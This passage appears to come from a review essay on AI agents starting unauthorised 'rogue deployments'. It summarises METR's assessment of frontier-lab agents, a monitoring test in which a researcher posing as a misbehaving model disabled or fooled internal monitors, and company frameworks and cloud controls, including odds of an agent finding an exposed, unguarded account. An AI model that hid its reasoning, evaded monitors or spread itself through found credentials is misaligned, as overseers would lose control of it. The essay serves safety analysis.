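| Main obstacles | Access controls and monitoring | Money, weights and upkeep |

It should therefore be easier to start an unauthorized copy inside a company, and also easier for the company to end it.

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May 2026, assessed whether agents at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start a "rogue deployment", a set of agents running autonomously without human knowledge or permission. The companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited written reasoning, and shared non-public information about how they used and monitored agents.

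METR concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but could not have made them highly robust. In its progress report, METR says agents could not have hidden a deployment of significant scale from an active investigation or kept it running against a high-priority effort to shut it down.

This matches the agents' uneven abilities. They could complete software projects that would take experts days or weeks when progress was easy to check, but did much worse when a task needed stealth, strategic judgement or an understanding of what an adversary would do. Starting a program on a cluster is mostly engineering, but hiding it from staff who are looking for it takes stealth.

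METR also tested monitoring from inside Anthropic, where one of its researchers played a misbehaving model. The researcher disabled or fooled the existing monitors with modest effort, but would have been caught almost immediately if the monitors could have read the researcher's notes. The most advanced models still relied on written reasoning for hard tasks, so METR thought these models would find it very hard to defeat the monitors. This protection could weaken if future models can plan without writing down their reasoning.

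The companies did not have the right to approve the report, but METR acknowledges that the process was not designed to provide robust accountability:

- A company could have withdrawn without METR disclosing it, up to the point when it approved the release of its information.
- Companies could remove non-public information, and METR noted this only when it judged the information highly relevant to its conclusions.
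- METR left out some unflattering claims that it could not solidly defend and that had little bearing on the assessment.
- It avoided inviting comparisons between the companies.

METR stands by its conclusions. These arrangements leave more doubt about how the companies differ than about the overall finding, which METR was free to publish.

METR expected rogue deployments to become substantially more robust within months and tentatively planned a similar exercise for late 2026. It does not appear to have published a second four-company assessment by November, but it has published two reviews of parts of Anthropic's August risk report.

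*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based solely on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review but made no redactions. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) drew on extensive non-public data. METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the company's models as of 15 July were low, but thought those models had plausibly crossed the company's early warning threshold.

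### Official reports and company frameworks

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) names three conditions for severe loss of control. An AI system must have the necessary capabilities, tend to use them harmfully, and work in an environment that gives it the opportunity. Provisioning bears on capability and opportunity. The report lists autonomous replication among the relevant capabilities. It also lists cloud access and permission to open accounts or make payments among the features of a risky environment. An operator can therefore reduce the risk from a highly capable agent by limiting its access.

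The report, published in February 2026, concluded that AI systems did not pose an immediate risk of loss of control, partly because models could not reliably pass the identity checks needed to obtain cloud computing. Like the similar RepliBench result, this finding is weak evidence about current models, because the report's chart of replication tests covers only Claude Sonnet 3.7 and GPT-4o.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, published in August, says that tests of whether AI systems can replicate or resist shutdown provide evidence about component capabilities but do not show that current systems can cause full loss of control. *Signals in the Noise* (2026) warns that current methods for profiling attackers assume human motives and working speeds, so investigators may misread an agent's activity.

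*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) lists agents that ignore resource quotas as one of its concerns about self-replication. Cloud providers enforce their quotas whatever an agent decides. A test in which the quota is only an instruction therefore shows whether the agent obeys it, but gives little evidence of whether it could expand in an ordinary AWS account.

AI companies have changed how they treat replication. Google DeepMind's first Frontier Safety Framework, from May 2024, had a warning level for models that could acquire resources and use them to run more copies of themselves on rented hardware. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* reports that past versions of OpenAI's and Anthropic's frameworks tracked autonomous replication as a capability requiring safeguards. This is inaccurate for OpenAI's April 2025 version, which placed replication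 in a research category for capabilities that did not yet meet its criteria for tracking, according to *Updating our Preparedness Framework*.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers loss of control separately and divides it into three tiers. Resource acquisition appears only in the top tier, where one example is a model that "can acquire resources and expand capacity against active countermeasures". An agent that rented servers while nobody was trying to stop it would not match that example. OpenAI calls these tiers exploratory, except for the parts about self-improvement.

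The framework also defines severe harm to include incidents that cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses. A small rogue deployment would fall far below this threshold, even if it taught an agent's copies how to survive. Companies that want early warning would need to track such deployments while they are still small.

### Whether ordinary cloud controls are enough

*The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss of control incidents* reports that many security specialists blame the 2026 incidents on companies that neglected basic precautions. The essay agrees that OpenAI's protections were inadequate and says known methods would have prevented the Hugging Face attack. But it does not consider the problem of controlling agents solved, and argues that controls will keep pace with more capable agents only if companies invest in them.

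The specialists' view makes good sense for an agent inside its operator's account. Permissions, quotas and separate accounts restrict the agent whatever its motive, so companies can use them now, without first working out how to give a model the right goals.

The weakness is that these controls protect only accounts whose owners have set them up. A company can restrict its own agent perfectly and still have no influence over a stranger's account, to which the agent may find a key. The agent also has to find only one suitable account. If 1% of exposed keys gave access to an account with broad permissions and no useful alerts, its chances would rise quickly with the number of keys it found:

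```
100 keys: 1 − 0.99^100 = 63%
300 keys: 1 − 0.99^300 = 95%
```

The 1% figure is invented, but the agents in the July attack did find working credentials that people had exposed online. An operator can reduce this risk by restricting its agent's internet access, limiting its cloud permissions and monitoring what it does. The risk remains when operators skip these precautions or want their agents to spread.

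AI as Normal Technology also argues that AI companies should be liable for what their agents do. Liability would give operators a reason to pay for controls that mainly protect other people. It would work less well against an anonymous operator, and an agent acting for nobody would have no operator to sue.

Cloud providers can protect careless customers by making safe settings the default. AWS's initial GPU quota of zero, for example, protects new customers who don't know about service control policies, but not established customers who have raised their quota.
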